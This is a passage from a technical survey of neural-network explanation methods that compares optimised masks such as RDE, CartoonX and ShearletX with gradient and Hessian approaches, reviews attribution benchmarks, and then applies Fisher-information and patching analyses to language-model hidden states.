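The method can also suggest why a network made a mistake. A network labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper", and in the CartoonX picture the man seems to be holding a baby. This interpretation depends on the viewer, and Kolek and colleagues show other examples where the explanation is not interpretable.

A relevance-ordering test on 100 random ImageNet photographs compared CartoonX with pixel RDE and seven other methods, including SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and LIME. For CartoonX, the test restored wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. CartoonX's distortion fell fastest when few coefficients had been restored. CartoonX also achieved lower distortion than pixel RDE with a sparser mask, at every penalty weight tested.

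A small share of well-chosen wavelet coefficients can describe a photograph much better than the same share of pixels, which is why wavelets are useful for compression. Kolek and colleagues checked that randomly chosen coefficients have no such advantage over randomly chosen pixels, but this does not rule out an advantage for well-chosen ones. The comparison with pixel RDE suggests that the change of representation helps, since pixel RDE and the wavelet method both optimise a mask. The experiment did not compare the optimised wavelet mask with a ranking of the wavelet coefficients by their gradients, which would isolate the benefit of optimising. The chain rule gives these gradients in one backward pass.

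### Edges that the mask invents

Optimised masks can also add features that are not in the original picture. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, optimised a pixel mask without any smoothness constraint for a photograph of a barn. The masked picture contained the outline of a barn that is not in the photograph, which the optimisation had produced through the pattern of bright and dark pixels. Averaging over random noise did not prevent this, because the mask adds the same outline to every noisy copy.

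Their measure of the problem, the hallucination score, is

$$\frac{\text{number of edge pixels in the explanation but not in the photograph}}{\text{number of edge pixels in the photograph}}.$$

The ShearletX method replaces wavelets with shearlets, which are elongated patterns at many angles. A few shearlets can therefore describe an edge. ShearletX also penalises the total brightness of the explanation, which removes the blurry patches that CartoonX tends to leave.

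In an idealised image with unlimited resolution, a mask on shearlets provably cannot create an edge. Where the image has no edge, the shearlet coefficients shrink very quickly at finer scales. Multiplying them by mask values between 0 and 1 cannot make them shrink more slowly, so no edge can appear. Real images have limited resolution, so the theorem holds only approximately for them.

On 500 ImageNet photographs, pixel masks without a smoothness constraint had extremely high hallucination scores. Very smooth pixel masks had scores near zero, and ShearletX's were moderately higher. A second measure divided the share of the class probability that a masked picture retains by the share of the image information that it retains. ShearletX scored much better on it than smooth masks, which also keep irrelevant details near the relevant ones. The unconstrained pixel masks, which add the most artificial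 edges, scored highest on one version of this measure. A measure based only on the network's output and the size of the mask can therefore give a high score to a mask that creates a new object.

Invented edges are a problem for pixel RDE too. The unconstrained mask in this experiment maximised the average probability of the predicted class, whereas RDE minimises the average squared change in the score. When the original probability is close to 1, the two goals are nearly the same. Macdonald and colleagues did not measure invented edges, so it is unclear how much these edges contributed to RDE's results.

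### What the relevance-ordering test rewards

The relevance-ordering test measures expected distortion, the same quantity that RDE minimises. In the 2021 follow-up, Macdonald and colleagues state that a single RDE mask is meant to optimise the test's curve at one budget, and that their ranking method optimises the curve's average. CartoonX also used the same kind of noise for the search and the test.

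RDE's lead still shows that its approximate search works well enough to beat rankings from other methods. That was not guaranteed, because finding the best mask is hard in theory, and the searches on digits and STL-10 used an approximation of the distortion, while the test ran the network on random pictures. Expected distortion is also the right measure for the claim that a model stays stable, on average, over a large set of inputs.

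It is weaker evidence that RDE gives better explanations in general. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) argues that methods which alter the input are closer to faithful than pure gradients, because they measure how the model responds when evidence is kept or removed. This defence is reasonable for judging which features suffice, but not for judging how the score responds to a slight change in the input.

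The experiments also do not show why the gradient maps did worse. As the two-feature example shows, a saliency map can do worse on this test even when the score is linear, so its poor results need not come from the local nature of derivatives. The comparisons on digits, STL-10 and ImageNet did not include a Hessian-based method or a mask chosen from derivatives to keep the output stable, so they do not test the 2021 remark that such masks tend to keep the output stable only near the input.

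The objection to noisy fillings also applies to the test. RDE does best on the first part of each curve, which shows the network's responses to pictures that are almost entirely noise. RDE optimises its mask for such pictures, while a gradient map describes the network near a real photograph.

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, show that a method can do very well on this kind of test without explaining the original prediction. They used the insertion score, which is the average probability of the predicted class as pixels are restored to an uninformative picture in order of rank. They optimised a nested series of masks to maximise this score, and the resulting ranking had the highest insertion score on every network they tested. But the maps were noisy and fragmented, and the optimisation could even produce the target class from a completely black picture.

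Zhang and McMillan then tested whether the insertion score depended on the same internal computation as the original prediction. For each photograph, they switched off channels in a late layer one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the class probability most, until that probability had fallen by half. They then measured the insertion score again with those channels still off. The optimised ranking kept about 80% of its score, so the partly restored pictures had mostly produced the right class through a different computation, which they call pathway rerouting.

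Their remedy blocks any step in the search that would move an internal activation further from its value on the original photograph. This made the score depend on the original channels again, but lowered the insertion score somewhat.

Their masks are optimised to make the raw score as high as possible against a fixed background, whereas RDE's are optimised to keep the score unchanged over many random fillings. This may make RDE less prone to rerouting, but low distortion does not rule it out, because distortion depends only on the output. With rerouting, the output could still be stable, but the kept pixels would be sufficient for a reason that had little to do with the original prediction.

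### Recent benchmarks

Newer studies compare optimised masks with gradient methods on measures that RDE was not built for. The broadest, *Soft Local Completeness* by Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, measures insertion and deletion scores on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion score is the average class probability as the test removes pixels, starting with the most relevant, so lower is better.

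They also used FunnyBirds, a set of 500 artificial pictures of birds from 50 classes. Its designers remove whole parts, such as a beak or a wing, to estimate how much each part matters. The network's training data included birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures resemble those it was trained on.

The table shows some of their results. The insertion and deletion scores (out of 100) are for the network DenseNet-201, and the FunnyBirds scores (out of 1) are for ResNet-50.

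| Method | Basis | Insertion | Deletion | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | gradients along a line | 44.1 | 11.2 | 0.63 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | gradients along an adaptive path | 41.9 | 12.3 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | gradients at a late layer | 58.0 | 13.0 | 0.72 |
| Meaningful perturbation | optimised mask | 43.8 | 14.9 | – |
| Extremal perturbations | optimised mask | 55.0 | 12.9 | 0.73 |
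| Soft local completeness | fit to randomly masked pictures | 60.5 | 9.1 | 0.78 |

Optimised masks have no consistent advantage in these results. Meaningful perturbation has the worst deletion score in the table, even though Fong and Vedaldi introduced it in 2017 with their deletion game. This may be because a single mask gives a poor ranking, as it did for RDE. Extremal perturbations, a smoother version with a fixed area, beat Integrated Gradients on insertion but not on deletion, and they score almost the same as Grad-CAM on FunnyBirds. On FunnyBirds with a Vision Transformer, they score 0.79, while two methods that use gradients inside the network score 0.87.

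Haddad and colleagues proposed the best method in the table. It hides random patches of the photograph and looks for attributions that, summed over the visible part, equal the network's response to that part. It does not optimise a mask or use the network's gradients.

The benchmark does not include the plain gradient, a Hessian method or RDE. Zhu and colleagues included the plain gradient in the experiments supporting their own method, which explores only a small box around the input. They also included MFABA, whose formula comes from a second-order Taylor expansion. MFABA's insertion score was slightly higher than the plain gradient's on three networks (0.146 against 0.134 on ResNet-50, for example) and slightly lower on the fourth, so second-order information helped little, at least in this form. But MFABA does not choose a mask from a Hessian computed at the photograph, and the experiments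 included no optimised masks.

They also varied the size of the box. On one network, the insertion score was highest when each pixel could change by about 10% of its brightness, and lower for both smaller and larger boxes.

Insertion and deletion tests can rank the same two methods in opposite orders. On ResNet-50, the plain gradient scored better than Integrated Gradients on insertion (0.134 against 0.058) but worse on deletion (0.085 against 0.028). Scores from different studies are not comparable, because the networks and test details differ. For instance, Zhu and colleagues ranked every colour value separately, while earlier studies had ranked the values within each colour channel.

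Another approach is to retrain the network on the altered pictures, so that they resemble its training data. An influential test called ROAR removes the pixels that an explanation ranks as most relevant from every picture, then retrains the network. A large loss of accuracy counts as a success for the explanation. Many popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) traces this surprising result partly to pixels with negative attributions. ROAR removes these pixels last because they count as evidence for another class, but they often lie on the object and contain information about the right class, which the retrained network learns to use. In an example with Integrated Gradients, removing 90% of the pixels by ROAR's rule left visible traces of the object. Removing pixels in order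 of absolute attribution led to lower accuracy than random removal.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the most relevant pixels instead, and then adapting the network to the reduced pictures. In the version that needs the least computation, they adapt only the final layer, which leaves most of the original network unchanged, and use a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time. This tests sufficiency without the problem of unfamiliar pictures, so it is well suited to RDE. They applied it to gradient-based methods but not to optimised masks. Applying it to masks would require a control for shape, because the shape of the kept region could reveal the class even if its contents do not.

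*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) builds the mask into the model instead. The mask covers part of the picture with noise before the classifier receives it. The classifier can use only what remains visible, so the visible part is sufficient by construction. This part often included more regions than the maps from other methods, and it may contain some the classifier did not need.

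Other measures compare explanations with the object's location. In *Extremal Contours*, Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025) criticise ordinary optimised masks as fragmented and overfitted, and search instead for a single smooth outline. Their outlines preserved the output about as well as the denser masks, and a larger share of the attribution fell on the object than with gradient methods or other methods that alter the input. Like Chang and colleagues' box measure, this one unfairly penalises accurate maps of a classifier that relies on the background.

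*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) tests its method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs against the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and five methods that average gradients, but not against optimised masks. The main gap is that none of these benchmarks, including those from 2026, compares an RDE mask with a mask chosen from a gradient and a Hessian.

### A test that would be fair to both sides

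Such a comparison would use binary masks and give both methods the same photograph, replacement distribution, number of features to keep and search algorithm. RDE would estimate the distortion of each candidate mask by running the network on altered versions of the photograph. The derivative method would predict the distortion from the gradient and Hessian at the photograph, using the formula that is exact for quadratic scores and Gaussian noise. Both methods would then optimise for sufficiency and differ only in the information they use about the network. Because the raw score of a ReLU network has no useful Hessian, the derivatives would have to come from a smoothed score, with a noise width fixed in advance.

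The test would then measure the distortion of both masks with fresh replacements at different distances from the photograph. For a replacement picture $v$, one can use $x + t(v - x)$ instead and increase $t$ from 0 to 1. If the 2021 remark is right, the derivative-based mask should do at least as well as RDE for small $t$ and worse for large $t$. The ripple function shows this pattern, and the switch happens at a noise size of about 0.007. If a derivative-based mask does worse than RDE even at small $t$, it must have some other fault, such as a poor search.

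The replacements for pixels outside the mask should include kinds that RDE did not use in its search, such as pieces of other photographs. A mask that does well only with the noise used to find it may reflect that noise more than the network.

Small artificial pictures would make the test much more precise. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) describes the XAI-TRIS benchmark, which has pictures of 8 by 8 pixels in which the relevant pixels are known. Its four tasks are increasingly non-linear, so they could show whether derivatives do worse relative to optimised explanations as the task becomes less linear. With 64 pixels, the Hessian has only 4,096 entries, and there are 635,376 ways to keep four pixels. A computer could estimate the distortion of every such mask and measure how much worse each method's mask is than the best one. The known pixels would be a useful second check, although a network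 may learn to use only some of them.

On photographs, where the best mask is unknown, Zhang and McMillan's experiment could replace this second check. Switching off the channels behind the original prediction would show whether either mask preserves the score through other channels.

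## The same comparison on a network's internal activations

Researchers face a similar choice when they explain a language model's internal activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector that every layer then updates. The vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. In the model Mistral-7B, it has 4,096 entries. Gradients, Hessians and masks all apply as before if we treat a hidden state $h$ as the input and the remaining layers as the function to explain. But a single entry of a hidden state usually has no clear meaning, so researchers keep or replace directions instead. If the columns of $U$ are $k$ perpendicular unit vectors, then $UU^\top h$ keeps only the part of $h$ in the subspace they span, and $h - UU^\top h$ removes that part.

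### A Hessian for the predicted distribution

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The usual measure of how much a change to the hidden state alters these probabilities, from $p$ to $p'$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{p'_t}.$$

It is measured in nats. At 0.06 nats, the altered model gives the tokens that the original model predicts about 6% less probability than the original does, on a geometric average. At 5 nats, it gives them about 150 times less.

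The divergence is zero when nothing changes and can never be negative, so its gradient at $h$ is zero. The leading term for a small change $\delta$ is therefore the second-order one:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top F\, \delta, \qquad F = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)J,$$

where $J$ contains the gradients of the raw scores of all tokens. The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. It is the Hessian of the divergence at $\delta = 0$, so it is a local measure, and it has the same form as the loss Hessian of a ReLU image classifier.

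In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) describes $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$ as half the variance of the changes in the raw scores, with each token weighted by its probability. Suppose "cup" and "glass" are the only possible next tokens and are equally likely. Raising both raw scores by the same amount leaves their probabilities unchanged. If one score rises by $\varepsilon$ and the other falls by $\varepsilon$, the formula gives $\varepsilon^2/2$, while the exact divergence is $\log\cosh\varepsilon$. Both are about 0.005 nats when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but when $\varepsilon = 4$ the formula gives 8 nats and the exact divergence is 3.3 nats.

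The Hessian of the ordinary training loss, which measures how well the model predicts the actual next token, can differ from $F$. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that the difference is at most $M\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the loss and $M$ is an upper bound on the curvature of the raw scores. The two matrices are therefore close when the model predicts the next token confidently and correctly.

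### Removing or keeping the most sensitive directions

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) studies whether adding noise to stored hidden states can stop an attacker from reconstructing the user's text. The answer depends on which hidden-state directions the model's predictions rely on. For each of many text snippets, Bell computed the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the last token's hidden state, then averaged $gg^\top$ over the snippets. This average stands in for the average Fisher matrix, and the active-subspace method builds its matrix in the same way. The eigenvectors with the 128 largest eigenvalues span what Bell calls the Fisher subspace.

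Bell then either removed this subspace from the hidden state at a middle layer or kept only this subspace, and ran the remaining layers. The table gives the median divergence from the original prediction, in nats.

| Model | Entries in hidden state | Fisher subspace removed | Only Fisher subspace kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 5.85 | 2.97 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 6.82 | 4.03 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 7.01 | 4.26 |
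| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2,048 | 0.006 | 3.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 0.013 | 3.77 |
| Phi-2 | 2,560 | 0.023 | 1.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 5.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 0.201 | 10.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 5,120 | 0.058 | 8.85 |

In the six newer models, removing the directions that the gradients identify as most sensitive hardly changes the prediction, while keeping only those directions severely degrades it. The older GPT-2 models show the reverse, although this depends on the number of directions. With 32 directions instead of 128, removing them from GPT-2 Small changed the prediction by 2.28 nats, and keeping only them changed it by 5.18 nats.

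This is weaker evidence for the 2021 remark by Kolek and colleagues than it first appears. The directions to keep were chosen using derivatives, and the output did not stay stable when the rest changed. But keeping 128 directions of Mistral-7B discards 97% of the hidden state's dimensions, and perhaps no set of 128 directions would do much better. The proper control is a random subspace of the same size. Bell reports this control for GPT-2 Small, where keeping 128 random directions gave a distortion of 6.34 nats, against 2.97 for the Fisher subspace. In GPT-2 Medium, keeping 64 random directions gave 9.21 nats, against 6.11. Using derivatives therefore gave better directions than chance in these two models. The results for the larger models lack this control, so a distortion of 5 to 11 nats there does not show that the directions were chosen badly.

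### Swapping parts of the hidden state between prompts

Setting part of a hidden state to zero may produce a vector unlike any the later layers normally receive. Bell therefore also tried a transplant between prompts on Mistral-7B, using 25 random pairs. This is close to testing expected distortion with replacements drawn from real data without regard to the kept part, as Janzing and colleagues recommended for input features.

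Replacing the Fisher-subspace component of A's hidden state with B's produced a median divergence of 0.03 nats from A's prediction and left the top token unchanged in 96% of pairs. Replacing everything except that component raised the divergence from A's prediction to 5.91 nats and reduced the divergence from B's from 10.4 to 0.59. The top token matched B's in 52% of pairs. Bell concludes that the prediction depends mostly on what lies outside the Fisher subspace.

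The 52% is lower than expected. Both swaps combine the Fisher component of one prompt with the remainder of the other, so with random pairs the prompt that supplies the remainder should determine the top token about equally often in both. The difference may arise because later layers also use the prompt's earlier tokens. The unswapped state reproduced A's prediction exactly, which suggests that Bell ran both hybrids with the rest of prompt A in place. If so, part of the evidence for A's prediction was outside the vector that Bell altered.

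### Why a sensitive direction may carry little

Bell's explanation is that a model can be very sensitive to a direction that carries little information its predictions use. For example, let the score be $10z_1 + z_2$, where $z_1$ varies between −0.01 and 0.01 from prompt to prompt and $z_2$ between −1 and 1. The gradient ranks $z_1$ far above $z_2$, but swapping in another prompt's $z_1$ changes the score by at most 0.2, while swapping $z_2$ can change it by 2. As in the earlier linear examples, the gradient is exact but doesn't account for how much each variable varies.

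In the real models, however, small variation does not seem to be the reason, because Bell found that the hidden states of different prompts vary about as much within the Fisher subspace as within a random subspace of the same size. Bell also argues that the local formula would predict a large effect from removing the subspace, so the later layers must compensate for the loss. If so, the formula fails because the change is too large for a local approximation.

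For the three largest models, a simpler explanation is that the chosen directions may not be especially sensitive. Bell estimated these models' Fisher subspaces from only 200 snippets. Within such a sample, 128 directions accounted for about 99% of the total squared length of the gradients. But when Bell drew 400 snippets and split them in half, the directions from one half accounted for only 5% to 7% of the total in the other, compared with about 3% expected for a random subspace.

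One of Bell's noise experiments supports the same conclusion. Adding a small amount of random noise to the whole hidden state of Mistral-7B worsened its predictions by 0.119 nats. Leaving the noise out of the 128 supposedly most sensitive directions, which make up 3% of the total, reduced this by only 4%, to 0.114 nats. If those directions held 99% of the model's sensitivity, leaving them undisturbed should have prevented almost all of the damage. This makes the mild effect of deleting them from Mistral-7B less surprising.

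TinyLlama, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2 provide better evidence, because Bell used 2,000 snippets for each and removing the subspace did even less damage. But their hidden states have more than 2,000 entries, and Bell advises using far more snippets than entries. The split-half check covered only the three largest models.

Xu uses stricter controls in an experiment on ten models. A linear map turns each model's final hidden state into raw scores, and Xu sorts directions in that state by how strongly the map amplifies them. The experiment replaces the state's component in a group of directions with its average over other documents instead of with zero. It then compares the effect with that of changes in random subspaces of the same size, rescaled to the same length as the original change.

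Changes along the 5% of directions that the map amplifies least moved the raw scores less than the random changes did, but altered the prediction several times as much on average. These directions carry much of the difference between the most likely tokens. The Fisher matrix captures this because it weights tokens by their probability, whereas plain distance between raw scores counts every token equally. No later layer can compensate for a change at this point, so we can't infer from Xu's result what happens at a middle layer, but the same controls would work there.

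### How well the local measure predicts small changes

The Fisher matrix $F$ very accurately predicts the divergence caused by small changes to hidden states. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, made small changes $\delta$ to hidden states in 11 models at three depths and compared the measured divergence with the prediction $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$, which has no adjustable parameters. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

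Picozzi's and Bell's tests differ in the size of the change and in the Fisher matrix they use. Picozzi computes the matrix at the hidden state being altered, whereas Bell averages it over other snippets. A few snippets with very large gradients can dominate this average, and the directions that matter for them may be irrelevant to a typical prompt.

The local measure can also rank some complete deletions by their effect. Picozzi used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In each of 303 trials on Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, Picozzi set one active feature to zero. The predicted divergence had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the actual divergence, compared with 0.896 for the feature's activation strength. Deleting a single feature is a much smaller change than discarding 97% of a vector's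 dimensions.

The local theory becomes less accurate as interventions grow. Picozzi steered models towards a chosen behaviour in two ways, along the plain gradient and along a gradient corrected with the Fisher matrix to disturb other predictions less. The theory predicts how many times more disturbance the plain gradient causes for the same change in behaviour. The correction's measured advantage fell gradually, from 92% to 86% to 76% of the predicted advantage, over three increasing sizes of intervention.

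Mudarisov and colleagues applied random changes of several sizes to the hidden states of larger models. The Fisher formula predicted the divergence well at moderate sizes, but at the smallest sizes the effect was too weak to measure reliably. For the loss on the actual next token, adding the Fisher term to the gradient barely improved the prediction, because the loss, unlike the divergence, usually has a nonzero gradient at the original hidden state. At almost every layer, changes along the directions with the largest eigenvalues of $F$ altered the output by orders of magnitude more than changes of equal length along the remaining directions. This is compatible with Bell's result, because adding a change along a direction can strongly affect the output even if deleting what the direction normally contains has little effect.

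### Attribution patching and activation patching

Much work on language models asks which components caused a particular answer. Activation patching answers this by actual replacement. A researcher might run a model on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Italy is", then repeat the French run with one component's activation copied from the Italian run. If the answer shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component matters. With $m$ as the score for the answer, $a$ as the original activation and $a'$ as the replacement, activation patching and its gradient shortcut, attribution patching, compute:

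$$\text{activation patching: } m(a') - m(a), \qquad \text{attribution patching: } \nabla m(a)^\top (a' - a).$$

Activation patching needs a new run for every component. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components from the two original runs and one backward pass, so it scales to models with many thousands of components.

The gradient estimate can be very inaccurate where the output saturates. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99, and a patch lowers the log-odds of "Paris" by 9.2, which reduces the probability to 0.01. The actual change is −0.98, but the gradient estimate is only −0.09 because the probability changes little with the log-odds near 0.99. Using the log-odds as the score would remove this error, but not errors from saturation inside the network, for example where an attention layer already puts almost all its weight on one token.

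Normalisation is another source of disagreement. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the log-probability of the next token would fall if a layer's hidden state were set to zero. The estimate is the dot product of the gradient and the hidden state. For each token, the method uses it to choose which layer's hidden state a sparse autoencoder should model.

This estimate would fail completely at the last layer. Many models, including the Llama model Zeng and colleagues used, divide the final hidden state by its own size before computing the raw scores. Making the state 1% longer or shorter therefore changes nothing, so the gradient along the state is zero and so is the estimate. Yet setting the state to zero would erase all the information the prediction depends on. Zeng and colleagues chose only among layers 3 to 11, where the layers that follow keep the estimate from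 being exactly zero, but estimating the effect of deleting an entire hidden state still extrapolates a local gradient over a large change.

Averaging the gradient along the straight line from $a$ to $a'$, as Integrated Gradients does for pixels, would correct both errors but require more backward passes.

Picozzi also tested attribution patching on the 303 deletions in Pythia-410M. One test was to predict each deletion's selectivity, the share of the total change in probability that fell on one chosen token. A measure that divides the squared gradient estimate by the Fisher cost had a rank correlation of 0.935 with the actual share, against 0.506 for attribution patching. However, attribution patching was better at predicting the raw size of the effect. It is designed to estimate size, not selectivity, so the 0.506 is no reason to distrust it for its usual purpose. The trials cover only 57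 features at one layer of one small model.

Activation patching can also miss components that matter. If two components supply the same information, as the two pixels do in $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, replacing either one alone may not change the output, and both methods will then assign no importance to either. Testing whether a set of components is sufficient requires keeping that set and replacing everything else, as RDE does with pixels and Bell's transplant does with subspaces.

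### Choosing a subspace by relevance

The Fisher subspace reflects only how sensitive the model is, while principal component analysis, the standard way to summarise a set of vectors by a few directions, reflects only how much the activations vary. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) combines sensitivity and variation in a method called principal relevant component analysis. The method was developed for image classifiers and works on the activations of an intermediate layer.

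Let $a$ be the activation vector for an image, and $c$ a vector describing how the output responds to each activation, such as the gradient. The method looks for the $k$ perpendicular directions that solve

$$\max_{U}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(U^\top a)^\top (U^\top c)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad U^\top U = I,$$

where the average runs over a set of images, for example all those of one class. A direction contributes a lot only if the activations have a large component along it and the output responds to that component. The best directions are the leading eigenvectors of the symmetric matrix $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[a c^\top + c\,a^\top]$. For comparison, principal component analysis uses $\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$, after subtracting the mean, and Bell's method uses $\mathbb{E}[cc^\top]$.

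For the score $10z_1 + z_2$ at the point $(0.01, 1)$, the relevance of $z_1$ is $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$ and the relevance of $z_2$ is 1. So $z_2$ is more relevant, even though the score is more sensitive to $z_1$.

But the method may choose any direction, not just an axis. In this example, the best direction lies about halfway between the two axes and has a relevance of 5.6. The direction perpendicular to it has a relevance of −4.5, and the two add up to the actual score, 1.1. Keeping only the best direction would therefore raise the score from 1.1 to 5.6. For a linear score, the method looks for the subspace that gives the highest score on its own. This is closer to Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game than to expected distortion, so a subspace with high relevance need not keep the output stable.

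Chormai and colleagues instead use relevance to split a heat map into meaningful parts. A related method in the same paper finds several subspaces at once. For a network that recognised a basketball scene, it separated the evidence into the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. The heat map for each part still comes from an existing attribution method, so if that method relies on a gradient at a single point, the parts are just as local.
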